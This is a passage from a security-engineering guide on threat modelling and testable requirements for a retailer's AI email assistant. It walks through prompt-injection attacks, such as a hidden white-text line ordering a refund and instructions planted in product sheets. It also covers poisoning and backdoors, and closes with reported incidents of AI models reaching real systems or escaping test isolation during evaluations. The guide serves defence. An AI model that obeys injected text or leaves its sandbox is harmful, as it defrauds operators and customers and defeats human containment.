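The case for limiting the AI component's authority is much stronger when an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 100 differently worded emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and he can then reuse the wording that worked. A clerk would probably become suspicious long before the hundredth email. Monitoring can help in the same way, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have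 to refine an attack. But a limit on authority works even if nobody notices the attack. If ordinary code stops automatic refunds at €2,000 a day, the fraudster cannot take more than that in a day, even if the other defences fail.

So the inference holds for a public inbox, where attempts take almost no effort. It is weaker for a tool that only summarises documents written by the company's own staff. The main reason to set limits at the outset is practical, since later ones would take away functions that people already use. The six agencies also recommend controls from the outset and a gradual start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent, because better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. By the time it peaked around 2010, many websites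 depended on databases and few had protected them.

People who build defences reasonably reply that a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. David C himself cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. With such a design, ordinary code in the email assistant might set the steps before the model sees the email: find the order, identify the complaint, apply the refund rules. The model would only fill in an order number and choose a reason from a list. An injected instruction could make it choose "parcel lost", but could not add a step or name a new bank account. A ban on all privileged tools would then be too strict, because it would rule out useful work that a carefully designed system can do with little risk.

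This reply rebuts the case for a blanket ban, but it supports limiting the AI component's authority early. Fixing the steps in advance is one such limit, and the team has to choose it before building. It also makes the component less flexible, and so less useful to anyone who wants an agent that plans its own steps. For the retailer, a sensible version of the privilege rule is that the assistant may do for a customer only what the retailer would let her do herself through an automatic form on its website.

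### Outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the cause

If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the harm to her is the same whether the cause was prompt injection, a model error or a bug in the lookup code. An objective such as "prevent prompt injection" covers only the first cause, so the team's objective should name the outcome, in this case disclosing a customer's address. To find such outcomes, NIST suggests asking who and what could be harmed, and when and how the harm could arise. Among 10,000 emails a month, some may come from people hiding from a violent former partner, and a leaked address could put them in danger.

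NIST also suggests setting a maximum tolerance for risk, above which the organisation will not deploy the system or will retire it early. NIST leaves the level to the organisation. Risks that are too difficult to work out can also be a reason not to go ahead.

The retailer can hardly promise that a model with variable output will never do something, so it should reserve "never" for outcomes that ordinary code can prevent, such as a refund to a card that did not pay for the order. For other outcomes, it can set a tolerable rate. No code can ensure that every draft describes the returns policy correctly, so the retailer might accept one misleading draft in 500. At 10,000 emails a month, 20 customers would receive a false promise. If that is too many, staff will have to check the drafts before they go out.

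### Who answers, and what each kind of model brings with it

A contract can divide the security work between supplier and customer, as Booth and colleagues recommend, but the retailer is still accountable to the people who write to it. The NCSC and CISA guidelines mainly address "providers" that build on hosted models or external services. A commentator quoted by Professional Security points out that the guidelines hold these providers responsible for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain. The retailer is a provider in this sense, even though it has not trained a model itself.

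NIST warns that a supplier's tolerance for risk may not match that of the organisation using its product. A supplier might accept an error rate that the retailer finds too high. NIST also advises treating a supplier's obstruction of risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. This advice is useful to a small customer, which may be unable to compel disclosure but can choose another supplier.

How much the retailer can leave to a supplier depends on whether it trains a model, fine-tunes one or calls a hosted one.

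| Route | Threats it adds | Threats it removes | Threats it hands to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Poisoned or unauthorised training data; attacks on the training code; theft of the weights | A tampered base model; unannounced changes by a model supplier | Few, mainly flaws in software libraries and rented computers |
| Fine-tune a model | Leaks of memorised private records; poisoned fine-tuning data; a backdoor in the base model | Unannounced changes, if the retailer runs its own copy | Poisoning of the original training data |
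| Call a hosted model | Exposure of customers' text at the supplier; changes to the model or its withdrawal | Attacks on a training system of the retailer's own | Poisoned training data; tampering with the model; theft of the weights |

Training a model gives the most control but takes by far the most work. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists 15 families of security controls, 11 of which apply in all four phases, from design to operation. Google warns that training on data without permission may force a company to retrain or retire the model. Google also describes how an attacker could combine file and network operations inside the model code to steal data, including passwords, from the training system.

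Fine-tuning avoids much of the cost, but the retailer would inherit any flaws in the base model. Google describes fine-tuning as leaving most of the weights frozen, so a backdoor in those weights could well survive. Using the archive of customer emails would also risk leaking its contents, and if the retailer fine-tuned through a supplier's service, it would have to send the archive to the supplier.

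With a hosted model, the supplier takes on responsibility for many of these threats. But a poisoned model would still harm the retailer's customers, and the retailer has little chance of detecting one. The retailer also remains fully responsible for the assistant's tools, permissions and documents.

None of the routes protects a language model from prompt injection when it reads strangers' emails. The retailer can avoid the problem by training a small classifier that only sorts emails into a dozen categories. A hostile email might get the wrong label, but the classifier could not carry out a written command. For drafting replies, a hosted language model is probably the most sensible choice for a company like this, as long as the model has narrow permissions.

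### Recording the decisions with the Map function

The AI RMF is a voluntary framework with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), Map is meant to establish the context of an AI system, so that the organisation knows enough to make an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy it. Map has five categories, divided into 18 subcategories. The right-hand column shows what the retailer might write.

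| Category | What the organisation records | In the email assistant example |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: context | Purpose, users, setting, relevant laws, risk tolerance, system requirements | Answers questions about orders; some customers are upset or write in a second language |
| Map 2: type of system | Task, method, limits of its knowledge, human oversight | Generative model; does not know what staff promised by phone |
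| Map 3: benefits and costs | Expected benefits, costs of errors, intended scope | Saves staff time; wrong refunds cost money; orders and returns only |
| Map 4: components | Risks and controls for each part, including third-party software and data | Hosted model; order database; document store |
| Map 5: impacts on people | Likelihood and size of each benefit and harm | Leaked address: unlikely but severe |

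This is a good record of purpose, context and affected people, and the last category makes a team consider people who never chose to deal with the system. It has a large gap as a security document because none of the 18 subcategories mentions attackers or security. Under subcategory 2.7 of Measure, the organisation is meant to evaluate security "as identified in the map function", but a team could complete every part of Map without identifying anything to evaluate. The playbook only briefly mentions misuse, adversaries and red teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses).

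NIST's AI RMF 1.0 names data poisoning and model theft as common concerns and refers readers to other NIST frameworks, including the SSDF, for security guidance. In an appendix, NIST concedes that the guidance available before 2023 did not comprehensively cover evasion, model extraction or membership inference. SP 800-218A has since filled part of that gap for development. NIST is also working on a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and proposes priorities from 1 to 3. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the December 2025 draft.

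NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity in the team, may therefore change, but the instruction doesn't cover the security gap. The retailer can deal with that gap by adding a column to its Map record for who might want to abuse each part and what they would gain, such as a fraudster who wants refunds or a stalker who wants an address.

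### Objectives for the email assistant

With these decisions made, the retailer in the example could write five objectives:

1. No customer learns anything about another customer's orders or personal details, whatever the cause. *Owner: data protection officer.*
2. The model reads only the email it is answering, the orders of that email's verified sender, and approved company documents. *Owner: lead developer.*
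3. The assistant pays only refunds that the customer could have claimed through an automatic form, only to the original payment method, and no more than €2,000 a day in total. *Owner: finance manager.*
4. No more than one draft in 500 promises something that the returns policy does not offer. *Owner: head of customer service.*
5. Staff can switch the assistant off at any time and still answer every email within two working days. *Owner: operations manager.*

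The third objective keeps the €200 cap on each refund. If fifty fraudulent emails each obtained €200, the daily limit would stop the payments after ten, and the retailer would lose €2,000 instead of €10,000. The fourth objective depends most on the model, so the retailer will have to test it repeatedly.

All five owners work for the retailer. The supplier's work affects several of the objectives, but the supplier would not bear the loss if the assistant failed to meet one. The owners will sometimes disagree. For instance, the head of customer service may want a higher daily limit before Christmas, and the finance manager may refuse. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, so the retailer should name the executive who settles such disputes.

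## Writing security requirements that can be tested

"No customer learns anything about another customer's orders" is a sound objective, but nobody can test it directly because it doesn't specify which part of the system must do what. A requirement has to be narrow enough that two people running the same check would agree on the result. For an AI component, a team can write some requirements as firmly as it would for any other software. Other requirements can only limit how often the model fails, and showing that it stays within the limit takes many more tests.

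### From an objective to a requirement

Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, trace each security requirement back to a part of the system and a threat to it, and forward to a rule in the code, a test and the resulting evidence. They want every requirement to identify who acts, on which resource, with which operation and under what condition. They consider "The system must prevent unauthorized access" too weak, and replace it with a requirement that forbids a regular user from reading, updating or deleting another user's resource unless an administrator role or an explicitly delegated permission allows it. A tester can turn the new requirement into half a dozen requests and know in advance which ones the system should refuse.

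In the email assistant example, the chain for one threat might look like this:

| Step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Objective | No customer learns anything about another customer's orders |
| Part of the system | The order-lookup tool |
| Threat | A fraudster forges a customer's address and asks about her order |
| Requirement | The tool returns an order only if the email has passed sender verification and the order belongs to that sender's account; otherwise it returns an error and logs the attempt |
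| Test | Try a forged address, a genuine address with someone else's order number, and a genuine address with its own order number |
| Evidence | Only the last request returns an order, and the log shows two refusals |

The links are most useful when someone later wants to remove a requirement because it slows the system down. Without them, as Grynets and colleagues point out, a team can't tell whether a control is necessary, obsolete or "merely decorative".

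How strict the check should be depends on the requirement. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) allows a requirement into its reusable catalogues only if, among other conditions, it comes from an authoritative source and has an automated test. That rule suits the lookup tool, but it would exclude most terms in a supplier's contract. The *Preface* to a draft of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) accepts testing, inspection or audit, which is more practical for a system that depends on another company's model.

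### Rules that ordinary code enforces

Ordinary code enforces the rule "The refund tool rejects any sum over €200, whatever the model outputs." A developer can test it in minutes with €199.99, €200.00, €200.01, a negative sum and a request with no sum. Because a reviewer can also read the code, the team can generalise from these few results to practically every other amount, and the results remain valid if the model changes or an attack is cleverer.

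A team should therefore enforce requirements in code wherever it can. For permissions, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a chapter from a pre-release draft of AISVS, requires application logic or a policy engine to enforce every access decision. Nothing the model writes, such as a claim that the user has permission, may override that decision. RAND's *Access Controls* recommends validating permissions on every request and writing unit and integration tests for the authorisation logic.

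Code can be wrong too. Suppose the retailer has already paid out €1,800 today when two refunds of €150 arrive at the same moment. Each check counts only its own refund and gets a total of €1,950, so both pass, and the day's total reaches €2,100 despite the €2,000 limit. This fault is well known, and developers can fix it by making one request wait for the other. A test can then confirm that later changes have not brought the fault back, whereas a prompt telling the model to be careful with refunds offers no comparable assurance.

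The main limitation is that code can check only what someone can express as a rule. It can compare two numbers, but it can't reliably tell whether a friendly paragraph about returns promises too much. The cap also allows every refund below the threshold, including one for a fraudulent €180 claim. Sometimes a team can turn part of a vaguer requirement into a rule. The retailer could use code to insert every refund amount and delivery date from the order record, and to reject any draft in which the model has written one itself. Staff would then only have to check the surrounding wording.

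### Limits on how often the model fails

Whatever the team cannot put into code needs a statistical requirement, which sets a maximum rate of failure. The retailer's objective of at most one misleading draft in 500 is a start. To test it, the team also has to specify:

- the emails to use, such as a random sample from the last three months
- the model version and its settings
- what counts as misleading, and who decides
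- how confident the team wants to be in the result

The definition needs some care. Two members of staff could easily disagree about whether "we'll sort this out for you" promises a refund.

The calculation is simplest for an attack test in which every attack fails. Let p be the true attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

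(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 20 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be about one in seven. To find the number of tests for a chosen limit, the team solves for n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.07, so the team needs 299 failed attacks.

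A team can also decide to tolerate one failure in the test, but then it needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Highest acceptable rate | Tests required if none may fail | Tests required if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.2% (one in 500) | 1,497 | 2,371 |

The team has to choose between the two columns before testing starts. If it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473, it has given itself a second chance to pass, and its real confidence is below 95%.

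Low limits take a lot of staff time to verify. If staff take two minutes to judge each draft, 1,497 drafts take about 50 hours, and they would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier changed the model. Even an assistant that misleads one customer in 1,000, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 1,497 drafts and so failing the test. The retailer might do better to show a rate of at most 1% before launch, have staff check every draft for the first few months, and use those checks to find out whether the assistant meets the stricter limit.

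### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but rewordings of the same attack are not independent. Suppose the retailer writes 30 attacks and makes ten variants of each. If the variants of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the retailer may learn little more from the 300 attempts than from 30, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what the system will face in use. This is reasonable for honest customers, whose emails next month will probably look much like last month's, but not for attackers. A fraudster whose first email fails will try something else, looking for the inputs that the assistant handles worst. A random sample from a list of known attacks may not contain any of these, so an unlisted attack could work nearly every time even if all 299 sampled attacks failed. In recent research,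 defences against prompt injection that stopped almost every attack in a fixed set have often failed once researchers designed new attacks against them.

A requirement about attacks should therefore specify the attackers' effort and knowledge. For example, the retailer could require that two experienced testers who know the prompt and the defences fail to obtain another customer's address within five working days. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates red teaming from 0 to 3 (none, informal, structured, automated). The top rating is a little misleading, since an automated tool that replays old attacks may find less than a person who adapts to the system's responses. The five-day test is also evidence only about those testers, so if considerable money or data is at stake, the team should look again for a rule that code can enforce.

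### Requirements that an AI component adds

An AI component still needs ordinary requirements, such as those for passwords and backups. It also needs new ones for its data, weights, prompts and supplier, and it changes what logging, rollback and human approval have to cover.

Data requirements cover provenance (where the data came from) and integrity (nobody has changed it without permission). Practice PW.3 of SP 800-218A covers both for training data, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk from collection onwards. For models obtained from elsewhere, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that producers issue signed attestations, which are claims about the model that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature shows who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. A customer should specify what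 the producer must attest to, such as the sources of the training data, rather than only require "a signed model".

Turning general goals for provenance into specific requirements takes work. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how researchers developed a format for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and datasets in a product. A group convened by CISA had published six use cases for such lists, but they were too general to check the format against, so one of the researchers first had to extract individual requirements from other sources, recording a supporting passage and a reason for each.

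Requirements for weights are easier to write. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends recording a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, for the approved weights and comparing it before deployment and at every update. For system prompts, it recommends version control, restricted access and different people to write, review and deploy them. No test can establish that a model will never reveal its prompt under attack. A team can instead require that the prompt contain no passwords, keys or customer data, which a scanner can largely check and which removes most of the harm from a leak. The AISVS draft similarly requires a team to keep secrets out of everything the model can see.

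Logs should let someone work out why an action happened. Under the same draft, logs should record the user who started the request, the permissions involved, the tool's parameters, any approval and the outcome. The retailer should add the model and prompt versions and the documents the assistant retrieved. Logging requirements easily become vague. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) sets out 75 security objectives that are meant to be checkable, but one calls for "sufficient telemetry to detect abuse". Farinha lists the logs and reports expected as proof, but a team would still have to decide what is sufficient. The retailer could instead require that, for any refund in the past 90 days, staff can find the email, the lookup and the payment within ten minutes.

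Task PO.1.3 of SP 800-218A tells organisations to communicate their requirements to suppliers, but compliance is hard to check. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organisations that deploy another company's AI system cannot reliably assess that company's security, and there are no agreed audit procedures. The retailer should therefore ask for things it can observe, such as a version identifier in every response, and have its own code raise an alert if the identifier changes. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* distinguishes between only pinning a version (fixing which one the software uses) and also verifying it. Pinning alone would not reveal that a supplier had retuned a model without renaming it, but sending the same few dozen test emails every night and comparing the results might.

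Rollback can mean returning to an earlier model or undoing something the system has done. To return to an earlier model, the retailer needs the prompt, documents and settings that went with it. The AI security specification from HITRUST, a certification body, covers the linkage between dataset, model and configuration. The AISVS draft requires a team to define and test ways of reversing the system's actions where feasible. The retailer can correct a misleading reply with a second email, but it can't recall an address that a stranger has read, so it needs a check before an address is disclosed.

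The effectiveness of human approval depends on how it is implemented. The AISVS draft requires that the person see the full details of the action, and that the approval apply to exactly those details, work only once and expire. Otherwise an attacker might get a clerk to approve €20 and then change the amount. These controls don't ensure that the clerk reads what she approves. The retailer could add a statistical requirement for how often staff must reject false requests, and test it by occasionally inserting one.

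For the email assistant, the retailer might write three of these requirements badly or well:

| Type | Badly written | Well written | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | The document store must be protected against poisoning. | The assistant uses a stored document only if its checksum matches the version that the policy owner approved. Otherwise it ignores the document and alerts the owner within 15 minutes. | Change one word in a test document and ask a question that depends on it. |
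| Supplier notice | The supplier must inform us of significant model changes. | The supplier gives 90 days' written notice before changing or withdrawing the contracted version, and every response contains the version's identifier. | Read the contract; inspect a sample of responses. |
| Human approval | Staff must oversee large refunds. | The refund tool holds any refund that would take the day's total above €2,000 until a finance employee approves that order, amount and payee. An approval works once and expires after 24 hours. | Approve €60, then try to pay €90, to pay twice, and to pay the next week. |

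The badly written versions could serve as objectives, but they fail as requirements because "protected", "significant" and "oversee" are so vague that everyone involved can believe the system complies.

### OWASP's verification standard

A team can take some of its requirements from AISVS, which OWASP describes as a catalogue of testable security requirements for AI-enabled systems. It is modelled on OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications. Version 1.0, the latest stable version, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics from training data to monitoring. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that deal with customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The retailer would aim for Level 2, as OWASP advises for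 most production systems.

Published descriptions give different sizes for AISVS. The programme for a June 2026 conference run by OWASP (2026) advertised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, while Xygeni, a security vendor, says OWASP released 514 at the same event. The pre-release draft refers to a chapter 14 that is not in version 1.0, so the larger figures probably describe earlier drafts.

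The numbering has also changed. In the draft, 9.4.3 requires audit logs that reveal tampering, but in version 1.0, C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A contract that cited only the number could refer to either requirement, so OWASP recommends including the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. Version 1.01 is already in development.

Under that requirement, an auditor can check whether a schedule for changing credentials exists, but a company that changed them once every ten years would pass. The team has to choose the interval, and AISVS doesn't offer a risk assessment method to help. AISVS also concentrates on the AI parts of a system, so the retailer would need ASVS or something similar for its web forms and staff accounts.

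Some requirements may conflict with the purpose of the system. The draft requires explicit human approval for privileged or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers. Taken literally, this would rule out all of the retailer's automatic refunds, even one of €12. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes the corresponding requirement in the released version as approval for "high-impact actions", which leaves more room for judgement. The retailer could then argue that small refunds within a daily limit have a low impact, and record that reasoning.

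Beard, a consultant at LRQA, recommends AISVS for design reviews, penetration tests and choosing suppliers. LRQA sells AI security testing and may benefit from this advice, but the advice is reasonable. OWASP's accompanying wiki should help, since it gives the threat behind each requirement, a way to verify the requirement and any known gaps. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has announced a separate standard for agents, the Agent Control Standard.

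Preliminary evidence that ready-made requirements improve security comes from ordinary software written by AI tools. Grynets and colleagues had a coding agent build a tennis court booking system and ran 221 tests that the agent had not seen. The typical number of failures was 50 without security requirements, 42 with ASVS, and 36 with a security model that included threats and requirements specific to the application. The largest gains were in areas such as business rules and the protection of administrator accounts, where a general standard has least to offer. The study covered only one application, and the researchers were testing their own method. Farinha reports a larger effect from his own requirements, which raised the share of security tests passed on a public benchmark from 77.4% to 93.0%. Both results suggest that a team should start from a catalogue, and the first suggests that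 it should then add its own requirements.

### Research on requirements for AI

Research on requirements engineering (finding, writing and checking software requirements) for AI has grown quickly but has paid little attention to security. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies published up to July 2023, compared with 27, 35 and 32 in three earlier reviews. The oldest relevant study it found was from 2017. Of the studies that applied established methods to AI systems, it lists 16 that used interviews and only one that used STRIDE. The main themes in requirements analysis were explainability and users' needs.

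This probably understates the work on security. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues searched for papers with "requirement" or "requirements" in the title, then followed references to find more, so they could easily have missed papers presented as security research. Their review also ends before most of the work on language models that call tools. But *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar impression. It lists dataset quality, energy efficiency, user preferences and interpretability among the general requirements it describes as recurring across uses of language models, and does not mention security.

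In the same research, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues found that specifying requirements was one of the most common challenges, which suggests that wording is a large part of the problem. Thirty studies proposed new ways to specify requirements, and only three used an existing one. Many of the proposed methods have had little independent testing, since researchers who validated a method had usually proposed it themselves. Practitioners therefore have little evidence to help them choose among the many methods available.

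Language models can help to write security requirements, but the requirements they draft appear to be weakest on testability. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers used five models to draft requirements for a cyber range, a simulated network for security training. They reduced 84 candidates to 27, which five experts then rated. The experts rejected very few and gave high marks for necessity, clarity, completeness and feasibility, but gave their lowest marks for testability.

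## Describing the system: data, models, tools and trust boundaries

A team can only look for threats in the parts of a system it knows about, so it has to describe the system first. The description doesn't need much detail. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* treats a data flow diagram as a simplified view, with just enough detail to understand the security properties and attack surface. It recommends labelling each arrow with the data type and transfer protocol. The retailer could draw a web form with three boxes: customer, website and order database. A similar drawing of the email assistant would not show the prompt, the documents, the supplier and the payment key, which are among the parts attackers are most likely to want.

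### What an attacker gains from each part

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) proposes working from the bottom up. The team lists the AI assets in the infrastructure used to develop and deploy an agent, then works out how each vulnerability, conventional or AI-specific, would affect them. This is a sensible starting point because the list of assets changes more slowly than the list of known attacks. For each asset, the team should consider separately who might want to read it and who might want to change it, since these are often different people.

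| Asset | What an attacker gains by reading it | What he gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Private records; clues to what the model handles badly | Behaviour of his choice in every model trained on the data |
| Weights | A copy of the model on which to rehearse attacks unobserved | A backdoor, with no change to the code |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The rules, and the gaps in them | Influence over every conversation at once |
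| Retrieved documents | Internal policies, prices or personal data | False answers, or commands to the model |
| Conversation memory | What earlier users wrote | Influence over later conversations |
| Tools | Their names and parameters, which show what an injection could achieve | A familiar function that now does something else |
| Credentials | Direct use of the tools or the supplier's service, without the model | Requests that run through an account he controls |
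| Logs | Copies of prompts, emails and replies | A false record, or none, of what he did |
| Third-party models and libraries | The version in use, and so its known flaws | Code or behaviour of his own inside every system that installs them |

The diagram should show every copy of the data, because copies are easy to overlook. Microsoft raises the problem of systems that replicate sensitive data across caches, which are temporary stores that let them avoid fetching the same thing twice. If a customer asks the retailer to delete her email, copies may remain in the log, the assistant's memory and the supplier's records.

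Google points out that a machine learning framework, the library that performs a model's calculations, is needed both to train the model and to run it. A flaw in the framework's code for reading images could let attackers run their own programs on the servers that use the model. A team that records which framework version trained each model can find the affected models when someone reports a flaw.

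The retailer's system diagram should include the model's weights and original training data, in a box marked as the supplier's, even though the retailer holds neither. If the diagram omits them, nobody is likely to ask how the retailer would find out that they had changed.

### How a model moves the trust boundaries

Microsoft's examples of trust boundaries include those between the public internet and a private network, between virtual machines, and between a user's memory and the operating system's. These boundaries, based on machines, networks and accounts, are still necessary, but a language model combines text from both sides of a boundary, and any of that text can act as an instruction. The team therefore has to know who could have written the text as well as where it was stored.

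Suppose 60 employees can edit the retailer's document store, which also takes in product sheets from manufacturers. Once the assistant retrieves from the store, permission to edit a product sheet also provides a route to the refund tool, even though nobody has changed an access setting. The accounts system used to keep those 60 people away from refunds, but now whatever code checks the model's requests has to do it.

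The order database has a similar problem. It is internal and well protected, but it contains gift messages that customers typed at checkout. An arrow labelled "order record, HTTPS" gives the type of data and the protocol, as Microsoft recommends, but doesn't show that a customer wrote part of the record. The retailer should add a third label for the least trusted person who could have written any of the text.

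The model's output then deserves no more trust than the least trusted text it has read. This rule is pessimistic, since the model will often ignore a hostile instruction, but it shows where checks are needed. Under the retailer's checksum requirement, the assistant uses only document versions that the policy owner has approved. Her approval is therefore the trust boundary, and she needs to know that she is vetting possible instructions as well as facts.

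### Microsoft's 2019 guidance, and what agents have added

Security engineers were redrawing trust boundaries well before companies connected chatbots to tools. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added advice on machine learning to Microsoft's existing threat modelling practice. It advises teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. The threat model should therefore include the data stores and the systems that host them. In one example, a company collects data on oil futures from a trusted website. An attacker who breaks into that site can poison the company's model without touching the company's own systems.

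Much of the guidance consists of questions for a design review:

- If someone poisoned or tampered with the data, how would the team know?
- Could it trace a bad record to the point where the record entered the dataset?
- If the outputs were wrong but caused no errors, would anyone notice?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores, which an attacker could record and use to copy it?

Marshall and colleagues also consider people who have legitimate access to the model. A partner could build a service on top of a face-recognition system and use it to produce deepfakes, so the team should know whether it can cut the partner off promptly. They insist that ordinary security still matters, because a weakness in the underlying software can make AI-specific attacks trivial to carry out.

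Most of this still applies, and Microsoft still refers teams to it for generative AI applications that handle sensitive data. But the review questions don't cover prompts or tools. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, whereas a poisoned document can affect the next email. The consequences of an attack have also changed. Marshall and colleagues compare some attacks on classifiers to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. That comparison is close to literal for a model that can pay refunds, but slightly strained for a spam filter, where control mainly means choosing which emails get through.

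Microsoft's 2026 list of entry points for unsafe input includes prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory states and external APIs. Memory is awkward to show in a diagram because data leaves the model and returns to it later. If the assistant kept notes on past conversations, an instruction in Monday's email could influence its reply to a different customer on Thursday. Keeping separate notes for each customer would prevent that, and the diagram should then show a trust boundary inside the memory store.

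Agents may also send text to other agents, and Microsoft advises teams to explicitly define the trust and permissions between them. Suppose the retailer added a second agent that read the assistant's notes and filed claims with couriers. A hostile email from a customer could then influence the second agent through those notes.

### The email assistant as a diagram

In the email assistant example, the diagram has eleven flows:

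1. A customer's email arrives in the retailer's inbox.
2. The assistant's program takes the text of the email and the result of the sender check.
3. The lookup tool returns the sender's order from the order database.
4. The document store returns relevant passages.
5. The program sends the supplier a single text, made up of the system prompt and the material from flows 2 to 4.
6. The supplier's model returns a draft reply and sometimes a refund request.
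7. The program passes the request to the refund tool.
8. The refund tool instructs the payment provider, using the retailer's payment key.
9. The draft goes to a member of staff, who checks it and sends it to the customer.
10. The program and both tools write to the log.
11. Employees and manufacturers add and edit documents in the store.

Boundary A separates customers from the inbox (flow 1), and boundary B separates the retailer from the model supplier (flows 5 and 6). Boundary C surrounds the refund tool (flow 7), boundary D separates the retailer from the payment provider (flow 8), and boundary E surrounds the document store (flow 11).

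Suppose a fraudster buys a jacket for €180, keeps it, and writes to complain about a loose seam. His email contains a hidden line, in white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to refund the order. The email passes the sender check at boundary A, which confirms only that it came from his account. In flow 2, the program extracts plain text, which removes the formatting and makes the hidden line look like any other. Flows 3 and 4 add a genuine order and returns policy. By flow 5, the hidden line is part of the same text as the retailer's instructions.

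The model returns a draft and a request to refund €180. The fraudster has influenced this request, but a careless team might trust it because it crosses boundary B from a reputable supplier. At boundary C, the refund tool checks that the sum is no more than €200, that the order belongs to the sender, that the money will go back to the original card and that the day's total is below €2,000. Every check passes, and the payment provider receives a valid key and pays. The member of staff sees the draft only after the payment, in flow 9.

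The trace shows that a flow is missing. The retailer's objective allows only refunds that a customer could have claimed through an automatic form, and a sensible form would check whether the jacket had come back. The refund tool cannot check this because it has no access to the warehouse's returns record. The retailer should therefore add flow 12, from that record to the refund tool, and make the tool refuse this kind of refund when there is no return. The record has to go straight to the tool, because if it went through the model, the hidden line could influence how the model reported it.

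An instruction planted in a product sheet would instead enter at boundary E and join the prompt through flow 4. It could then affect every email about that product. Any refunds would go to the customers' own cards, so the person who planted it would earn nothing unless he was one of those customers. A resentful former employee, however, might be content to cost the retailer €2,000 a day. Flow 12 would stop most of these refunds too.

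### Training and evaluation environments belong in the diagram

Teams naturally draw the system that customers will use and leave out the places where they train and test it, even though those places have their own data, credentials and network connections. Google warns that code with excessive access to data could silently poison a model during training, and that an attacker might write to the storage that supplies future models. A training job should therefore have access only to the data it needs. Attackers could also poison a model through human feedback, since developers may train it on people's ratings of its answers. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on customers' ratings, fraudsters could give top marks to every reply that promised a refund.

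Test environments can put real systems at risk even when the scenarios inside them are fictional. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. This happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without the misuse safeguards of the released products, because the purpose was to measure what the underlying models could do. Running them this way is safe only if the environment contains them, and the companies involved assumed that it did.

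The prompts described the models' environment as a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, and neither company knew. Anthropic says that validating every internet route beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

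A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The boundary that failed was the one protecting everyone other than Anthropic. A diagram drawn to protect Anthropic would have shown little at risk, because the evaluation machines had no access to its sensitive systems or customer data.

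Even a correctly configured test environment may not contain a model. OpenAI disclosed that its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep the model's API keys outside the test environment, and monitor each run so they can end it if the model leaves its scope.

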